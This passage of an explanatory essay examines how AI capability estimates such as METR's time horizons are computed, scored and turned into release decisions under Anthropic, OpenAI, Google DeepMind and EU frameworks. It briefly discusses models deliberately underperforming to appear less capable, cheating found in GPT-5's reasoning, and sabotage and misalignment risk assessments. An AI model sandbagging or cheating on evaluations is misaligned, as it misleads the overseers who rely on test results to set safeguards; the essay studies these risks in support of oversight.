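*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

When *t* equals *h*, this probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family. This amounts to minimising a weighted logarithmic score.

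For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.59. On that curve, the model completes 81% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, since the suite had no tasks that long.

METR calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

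In a January 2026 note, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author, who helped develop the measure, admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At the end of that month, METR introduced a larger task suite. According to METR (2026), this reduced the interval's upper bound from more than four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks.

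The larger suite soon had too few hard tasks as well. Cotra counted 19 tasks that would take a human more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because so few tasks were beyond its reach, which left little evidence of the task length at which it stops succeeding. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer tasks, but the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

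### How much the analysis matters

The bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but other reasonable analysts might have fitted the same results differently. In its March note, METR tried several alternatives. The table shows how each changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, originally 12 hours, but the figures for other curves and for capped task lengths are METR's ranges for recent models in general.

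| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Fit other plausible curves | Falls by up to 35% |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls to 7 h 11 min |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | Falls by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by roughly 25–40%, with great uncertainty |

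The first result looks absurd because improving the model's performance lowers its estimated ability. This happens because the curve allows almost no chance of failure on trivially short tasks. Models do sometimes fail them, and the curve can only fit these failures by becoming flatter overall. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer horizon. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

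The result for public tasks depends on very little data. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 completed one of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never completed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

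These changes all lower the horizon, but others raise it. METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times are all too long or all too short by as much as individuals' times typically differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

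In the same reanalysis, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. This stability is useful for predicting next year's models, but much less useful to a developer who has to judge whether one particular model is above or below some level.

### Scoring ability on unseen tasks

An estimate of a model's ability implies probabilities of success on tasks not used to make the estimate. Those probabilities can be scored, even though nobody observes the ability itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this with METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group.

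They used the Brier score, the logarithmic score and elementary scores for probabilities around 0.5 and 0.8. The elementary score at 0.5 directly tests the model's estimated 50% horizon, because a forecaster loses points only when the model fails a task shorter than that horizon or completes a longer one.

Nguyen and Fithian compared a version of METR's curve with two more flexible ones, which let task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take. The flexible curves had better average scores on all 12 combinations of score and task weighting. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because tasks that take humans 2 minutes were about as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Two forecasts can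 thus be wrong about the horizon by the same factor but wrong about ability by very different amounts.

A model passed all of its attempts at a task or failed all of them 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks, just as consecutive hours of wind provide less information than independent ones.

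This kind of testing lets evaluators partly score ability estimates, and they could do more of it. But the unseen tasks come from the same suite as the others, so a good score shows only that the estimate works for similar tasks. METR's January note reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It also explains that a suite of this size can't support estimates at very high reliability, because measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly marked.

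### Why the interval is not a predictive density

The wind forecaster's density for noon tomorrow gives probabilities for a number that a meter will record. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 describes how much its horizon estimate would vary if METR drew its tasks again from a similar pool. Nobody will ever observe the true horizon, so nobody can check whether the interval contains it, let alone whether 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

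The interval also does not show how probability is spread between its two ends. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true horizon is between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes. To get that probability, an evaluator has to combine the test results with a judgement about how likely different horizons were before the test. An evaluator who wants a forecast that others can check could instead give a probability for each possible number of tasks the model will complete out of 40 new ones.

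Resampling also can't correct for a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability. Suppose the invented model from earlier, which completed 22 of 40 hacking tasks, could have completed 30 with better tools, or if it had not deliberately failed some tasks to appear less capable. Its true success rate on such tasks would be around 75%, but resampling the 40 results gives a 95% interval from about 40% to 70%. With 400 tasks and the same problem, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 60%, which would make the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer.

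METR tries to prevent this by experimenting on a small, separate set of tasks to find the software and settings that suit each model. It also checks whether the model had a large enough text budget. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review found many cases of cheating, which inflate the results if evaluators count them as successes. All of these checks rely on judgement, and the bootstrap doesn't include their uncertainty.

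Even with much better access, two careful parties can disagree about an existing model. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive unpublished data on how much its models were speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Further evidence may narrow a disagreement like this, but no single later observation will settle it the way the next day's meter reading shows how accurate a wind-power forecast was.

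### Twenty releases without harm

Serious harm is at least an event, so in principle a forecast of it can resolve. The trouble is how little each release reveals. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 models a 1% chance of causing serious harm within a year of release, and another gives each model 3%. The developer releases all 20 and none of them causes serious harm. The first forecaster gave this record a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the second gave it 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If we treat the releases as independent, the record favours the first forecaster by a factor of only

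(0.99/0.97)²⁰ ≈ 1.5.

Someone who first thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the first a 60% chance of being right. The logarithmic score doesn't distinguish them any better, because the difference between their total scores is the logarithm of the same factor. The record doesn't rule out much higher risks either, since a forecaster who had said 10% every time would still have given this record a 12% chance.

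For the factor to reach 20, the developer would need about 147 harmless releases in a row. Even if 1% is the right figure, the chance of that is only 23%. A single harmful release favours the second forecaster by a factor of three, which cancels about 54 harmless releases. Allowing for harmful releases at the 1% rate, the expected evidence would reach a factor of 20 after about 325 releases. A wind trader in a market with 15-minute intervals makes that many decisions in about three and a half days.

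Real releases provide even less evidence, because they are not independent trials of the same risk. Each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't, so a harmless year with the old ones is weak evidence about the new one. A single method of getting around safeguards may also work on several models at once. It is also often unclear whether an outcome counts. If the forecast was about an attack that would not have happened without the model, someone has to judge after a real attack what the attacker would have done without it.

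### Models that nobody releases

A wind farm's meter records its output whatever the owner bid, but a developer who withholds a model never learns what would have happened if people had used it. Developers withhold the models that look most dangerous, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20 models a 1% risk of serious harm and five others a 20% risk, and the developer releases only models with a risk below 5%. Only the 1% forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If the true risk of the five withheld models was also 1%, the developer withheld them unnecessarily because of an error that nobody will discover. Suppose instead that the forecaster makes the opposite mistake and gives a 1% risk to five models whose true risk is 20%. The developer releases them, and there is a 67% chance that at least one causes serious harm.

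Mistaken reassurance is therefore much more likely to be discovered than mistaken alarm. A forecaster who mainly wants to avoid an embarrassing record could give high probabilities, since the developer would then withhold the models and the forecasts would never resolve. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only if the forecaster expects the score to be calculated whatever they report.

Releasing a model with restrictions leaves a similar gap. If the developer serves only vetted customers and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been harmless or the vetting may have worked. Evaluators can use this outcome to score a forecast of what happens with vetting, but not a forecast of what would have happened without it. If a rival later releases a similar model to everyone, the result would provide some evidence about release without vetting, but potential victims may have improved their defences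 by then.

### Partial repairs

One response is to score forecasts of more common events that come before serious harm, such as outside testers defeating a model's safeguards within a month. Suppose the two forecasters give this event probabilities of 10% and 30%. If it doesn't happen in any of the releases, reaching a factor of 20 takes 12 releases instead of 147. The forecasters and anyone choosing between them would learn much faster.

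But they might agree about the safeguards and disagree about how often a failure leads to serious harm. Suppose both put the chance of safeguard failure at 10%, but one thinks failure leads to serious harm 10% of the time and the other 30%. The overall risks are again 1% and 3%, and no number of safeguard tests will distinguish between them. Scoring the intermediate event leaves the last step untested, and most of the disagreement may be about that step.

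Near misses, such as an attack prepared with a model's help that failed only because somebody noticed it in time, are closer to the event that matters. They could show whether forecasters are right about which models are more dangerous. They are less useful for checking whether a risk is 1% or 3%, because that requires knowing what share of near misses would have ended in disaster. The count also depends on how hard people look. A developer who monitors users closely may find more near misses than a careless one, even if its risk is lower.

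A forecaster might make conditional forecasts, such as a 0.5% risk if the developer serves only vetted customers and a 2% risk if it serves everyone. The developer then knows which decision each probability assumes and can use both before choosing. Afterwards, an evaluator can score only the forecast for the chosen option, because the other never resolves. The scored forecasts are still a selective sample, since the developer chose partly based on the forecasts.

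Developers could fill part of the gap by randomizing some choices. A developer introducing a new feature gradually could randomly select which customers get it first, then compare rates of minor misuse between customers with and without it. This would test forecasts of harms that are frequent and stay within one customer's account. It wouldn't work for a catastrophe, because one customer with access could harm everyone, including the customers without it. And no one should release a model they believe to be very dangerous just to score a forecast.

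## How developers and regulators turn estimates into verdicts

AI developers have to decide on releases without the long record of outcomes that a wind trader can consult. Many have written policies in advance for making these decisions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. These policies set capability thresholds, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do, so a developer also needs a rule for comparing an uncertain estimate with a threshold. The wording of a policy usually implies such a rule, even if its writers didn't intend one.

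### Three rules for the same estimate

In an invented example, a policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model's 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. Evaluators describe their beliefs about a new model's horizon with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 12 hours and a 5% chance of exceeding 60 hours. The chance that the model has reached 40 hours is then about 11%.

| Wording of the rule | Number taken from the estimate | Compared with | Stronger safeguards? |
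|---|---|---|---|
| "We determine that it has crossed the threshold" | Median: 12 hours | 40 hours | No |
| "We cannot rule out that it has", tolerating a 10% chance | 0.9 quantile: 42 hours | 40 hours | Yes |
| "We cannot rule out that it has", tolerating a 20% chance | 0.8 quantile: 27 hours | 40 hours | No |
| A sixfold safety margin | Median: 12 hours | 6.7 hours | Yes |

The most natural reading of "we determine" is that the developer acts if the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold, which means comparing the threshold with the median. "We cannot rule out" sets a much lower bar. If the developer tolerates a chance *ε* of being wrong, it acts when

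Pr(horizon ≥ threshold) > *ε*,

which is the same as acting when the 1 − *ε* quantile is above the threshold. Without a value for *ε* the rule is incomplete, as the two middle rows show.

"Determine" can also mean that the developer waits for convincing evidence. Two developers could publish the same 40-hour threshold but require different evidence before acting. With this much uncertainty, a developer who acts only when 90% sure that a model has crossed the threshold would wait until the median reaches about 140 hours. One who acts unless 90% sure that the model has not crossed it would act when the median reaches about 11 hours.

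A safety margin keeps the central estimate and lowers the threshold instead. In the example, the sixfold margin has the same effect as using the 0.97 quantile, but only for this amount of uncertainty. Suppose better tests left the median at 12 hours but reduced the chance of exceeding 18 hours to 5%. The chance that the model had reached 40 hours would then be less than one in a million, yet the margin would still require stronger safeguards. If much worse tests left the same median but a 5% chance that the horizon exceeded 240 hours, the margin would match only the 0.84 quantile. A margin is easier to apply because it doesn't require a distribution, but a developer that reduces its uncertainty still faces the same threshold.

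### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy used a safety margin measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to raise an alarm once a model came within a sixfold increase of the danger threshold. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm would therefore be tested again while it was still a 1.5-fold increase below the threshold.

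To set such an alarm, evaluators have to predict what a model trained with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, because "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

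The second version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure. This was reasonable, since a precise margin is not very useful if nobody can say how much protection it gives. But the policy instead required models to be "sufficiently far" from a threshold, so readers could not tell how much protection Anthropic wanted.

### Acting as though the model has crossed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was safe. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the main threats, and to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get dangerous results from the model, and to informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next round of testing. If it couldn't make this case, Anthropic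 promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

This is a quantile rule. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it would still be "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction". The policy never expressed this standard as a probability. In another footnote, Anthropic said it aimed to improve the informal forecasts until people could rely on them for risk judgements, which implies that people couldn't yet do so.

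Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3, which included stronger security against theft of the model and automated filters against misuse. Version 2.2 required these protections for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for earlier models, although it had not determined that Opus 4 had it.

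The airport's "yes" to fog has the same ambiguity, since it may mean only that fog is likely enough to matter. Anthropic avoided part of the problem by stating separately that it was taking precautions and that it had not determined that the threshold had been crossed. But its announcement is consistent with either a 10% or a 60% chance of a crossing, so anyone with a different tolerance for risk would still have to make their own estimate.

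### A threshold that became harder to rule out

For AI research, version 2.2 also included a margin. A model would reach the lower of the two thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a human 2 to 8 hours. This was much easier to test than the threshold itself, but it could rule out the threshold only while models still failed such tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human that long.

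On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Its conclusion relied on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required a similar argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals.

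Anthropic thus took one of the precautions for a model over the threshold while concluding that the model was under it. That is a sensible hedge, but it makes the official verdict less informative. If a developer does much the same whether or not it concludes that a model crossed the threshold, outsiders can't infer from its actions how confident it was.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic's old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare higher thresholds crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Subjective assessments make this incentive more worrying, because an assessor who is reluctant to declare a threshold crossed can avoid doing so without misreporting any test.

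### From thresholds to weighing risks and benefits

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It no longer implied that it would pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptably low.

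The new policy introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It must then explain whether, and why, it believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk from competitors' models, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

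This resembles the cost-loss rule more closely than the old thresholds did. A threshold triggers the same response however useful a model is, whereas the cost-loss rule compares the cost of protection with the loss it is likely to prevent. But Anthropic doesn't have to quantify the probability of harm, its size or the benefits. A developer that decides how much weight to give each of these after seeing the model can justify almost any release.

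Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more positively because they doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They expect much less reaction to a report that finds unacceptably high risk but justifies deployment anyway than there would have been to a pause.

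### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in December. Its four thresholds imply different standards of proof.

| Threshold | Key wording | Implied standard |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Not specified |
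| New chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Not specified |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "it is plausible these AI systems could" carry out severe sabotage | A fairly small chance is enough |
| Automated research | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation | Central estimate for the doubling, a smaller chance for its cause |

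Anthropic reaches its automated research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 9-fold a year at the baseline rate, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

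Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the definition refers to progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a dramatic AI speedup of research would not count if other factors offset it and overall progress stayed constant. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A forecaster who gave a probability in February that Anthropic would cross the threshold by December might therefore have been predicting a different event from the one Anthropic now uses.

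### A factor of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

Anthropic's August 2026 report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2. If the error in the 1.97 estimate were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor was at least 2. A developer who acts on the central estimate would conclude that the doubling hadn't happened, but one who has to rule out a doubling couldn't do so and would have to act.

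METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, according to Zinner. Both views are consistent with a probability a little below one half, so the two organisations could agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025.

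On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. The next day, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the system card was about one model and the filing was about where Anthropic's research was heading.

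Letting a forecast trigger the threshold makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But Zinner points out that the company didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, nobody will be able to score the forecast, even though it led to a formal verdict.

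### Risk in words

When Anthropic launched version 3.0, it said that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are expressed in words. One is that undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

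To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a reader has to combine these claims. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. That leaves a 0.8% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another reader might choose 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%. Both interpretations are fair, but the second risk is more than five times the first.

The overall labels are just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In August it raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from the new label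 whether Anthropic now thought the risk was twice as high or 20 times as high.

Comparisons between models partly make up for this, but a mistake in one assessment can carry over into the next. Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk, partly because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already placed in that category. If Anthropic was too optimistic about Fable 5, it was probably too optimistic about Opus 5 as well, so the two verdicts are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

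Outsiders can still find fault with a verdict expressed in words. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Errors can also come to light without any harm, because people can check whether a safeguard was switched on even if they can't check whether "very low" was right. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic downgraded one of its own February verdicts after discovering that the filters had been off for these chats for 11 months.

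Anthropic might reasonably object that a precise probability would suggest more knowledge than it has. A range would address this objection. A developer who writes "between 0.1% and 2%" admits a great deal of uncertainty but still tells readers that it doesn't mean 10%.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI uses automated tests to indicate whether a model may have crossed a threshold, and can follow them with slower investigations by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards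 before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

The test in OpenAI's framework is whether a model has reached a threshold, which suggests using a central estimate. In practice, OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4, but its policy required that approach, whereas OpenAI took it as a precaution.

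Google DeepMind relies more on margins. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds on its tests, which a model should trigger before it reaches such a level. In the first version, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, so the alerts had to leave enough room for models to improve between tests. The September 2025 version kept the alerts.

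In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind began preparing its response, though it judged that the model had not reached the critical level. With two cut-offs, a small change in the estimate is less likely to move a developer straight from doing nothing to applying its strongest safeguards. Someone still has to decide how far apart the cut-offs should be, which requires the same kind of prediction that Anthropic found it couldn't make confidently in 2024.

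### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that such models could cause. They must then judge whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.

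The code comes closer to the wind-power framework than the developers' own policies do, because it explicitly allows companies to express risk as a probability distribution. But it also allows a label such as "moderate" or a grid that combines a rough likelihood with a rough severity, so a company can comply without giving any probabilities.

The code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that might fail. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Wind forecasters also take past accuracy into account, for example when events given a 10% chance have been happening 15% of the time. For AI, the instruction is sensible but hard to follow, because so few past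 assessments can be checked against outcomes.

### The rules compared

| Framework | What the developer estimates | How it deals with uncertainty | What triggers action | Stated confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities, risk after safeguards, and benefits | Words such as "very unlikely" and "plausible" | Meeting a threshold calls for planned safeguards; release depends on weighing risks against benefits | None |
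| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether capabilities are High or Critical, and whether safeguards are sufficient | Expert judgement, with some models treated as High as a precaution | High capability before release; Critical capability during development | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | How close a model is to a critical level | Alerts set below that level | An alert starts a response plan; reaching the level calls for safeguards | None |
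| EU Code, July 2025 | Probability and severity of harm | A score, grid or distribution, plus a safety margin | A risk that is unacceptable once the margin is included | None |

None of the four states how confident a developer must be before treating a model as below a threshold or a risk as acceptable.

### One release, from evidence to safeguards

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic released the model with the same biological safeguards as the earlier Fable 5.

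The conclusion about new weapons appears to rest on a central estimate, since Anthropic treated the model as below the threshold despite its doubts. Under version 2.2 of the policy, similar doubts could have forced the company to treat the model as above the threshold. The choice matters less under version 3.4 because the known-weapons threshold already commits Anthropic to ASL-3 protections, and the new-weapons threshold mainly commits it to protections at least as strong across a wider set of uses. A better estimate is worth less to the developer when the verdict has less effect on the safeguards, just as the grid operator gained nothing from a forecast when it would have started the backup station every day anyway.

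Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It judged that the model was well below the level of its human researchers and was speeding up their work no more than current trends would suggest. METR's external tests were consistent with this. Ten weeks later, Anthropic declared that it had met the automated research threshold because of what it expected from future models.

The next release applied different verdicts to different users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. The likelihood of misuse and the harm from blocking legitimate work differ between the two groups of users, so a single estimate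 of capability can justify two different release decisions.

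## Release as a decision under uncertainty

The cost-loss rule shows how release decisions depend on costs as well as on estimates of capability. It suits wind traders because they know roughly what their errors cost and their bids don't change the wind. Neither condition clearly holds for a developer releasing a model.

### Safeguards as protection

Suppose a developer can add stronger safeguards to a model before releasing it. Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards, including engineering work, lost time and the legitimate requests they block. The safeguards make a difference only if the model's ability *H*, which nobody knows exactly, is above some threshold *h*. In that case they prevent an expected loss of *L*, which already allows for the chance that nobody would have misused the model. By the cost-loss rule, the developer should add the safeguards when

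Pr(*H* > *h*) > *C*/*L*.

Let *α* = *C*/*L*. This rule is then the same as acting when the 1 − *α* quantile of *H* is above *h*. A policy's "cannot rule out" test has the same form, but here the costs determine the tolerance *α*.

A developer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.10 therefore needs only the 0.9 quantile of the model's ability. Any other developer also needs only one quantile, which depends on its own cost-loss ratio. The median is the right one only for a developer whose safeguards cost half as much as the loss they would prevent.

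### Claude Opus 4.5 at two thresholds

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours, with a 95% interval that reached up to 20.4 hours. To apply the rule, we have to treat this interval as a statement of belief about the true horizon, which strictly speaking it isn't. We also have to assume a shape for the distribution above 4.8 hours. A log-normal curve, on which the logarithm of the horizon is normally distributed, is a convenient choice. Its standard deviation is ln(20.4/4.8)/1.96, or about 0.74, and the chance that the horizon exceeds *h* hours is

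1 − Φ(ln(*h*/4.8)/0.74),

where Φ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution.

The table applies this to two hypothetical thresholds.

| Threshold | Is the central estimate above it? | Chance that the horizon is above it | Safeguards at a ratio of 0.10? | Safeguards at a ratio of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | No | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 16 hours | No | 5% | No | Yes |

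The quantiles give the same answers. The 0.9 quantile, 12.4 hours, is between the two thresholds, and the 0.98 quantile, 21.9 hours, is above both. A developer who looked only at the central estimate would add no safeguards in any of the four cases.

The width of the interval can change a decision even when the central estimate stays the same. METR's error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If the error bars for Opus 4.5 had been that size, the chances of exceeding the two thresholds would have been about 8% and 0.03%. The developer with a ratio of 0.10 would then have added no safeguards at either threshold, and the one with a ratio of 0.02 would have added them only at 8 hours. Two of the four decisions would have changed.

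The example also assumes that the danger begins abruptly at the threshold, but a real loss probably rises gradually with ability. The developer would then have to average the preventable loss over the whole distribution and compare the result with *C*, and could not decide from a single quantile.

### Whose loss it is

A wind trader pays the penalties for a bad bid, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought access to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) represents this with a developer who maximises profit minus a share *χ* of the harm. This developer acts on a cost-loss ratio of *C*/(*χL*) instead of *C*/*L*.

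Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million, of which the developer would bear a fifth. The ratio is 0.02 for society as a whole and 0.10 for the developer, so the last two columns of the table can describe the same release. At the 16-hour threshold, a developer who considers only its own losses skips safeguards that are worth their cost to society. A better forecast wouldn't help, since everyone already agrees on the 5%. Conversely, a developer worried about its own liability may be too cautious if outsiders would benefit greatly from the model.

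People also disagree about how large the loss is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success, the harm per success and an exposure factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, the paper estimates that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public level to bring this below $1 billion.

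The result is proportional to the estimated current cost of cybercrime worldwide, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Exposure would have to be cut to 7.4% if the true cost is $100 billion, and to 0.7% if it is $1 trillion. A vetting scheme that let through 3% of the exposure would therefore be acceptable at $100 billion but not at $1 trillion.

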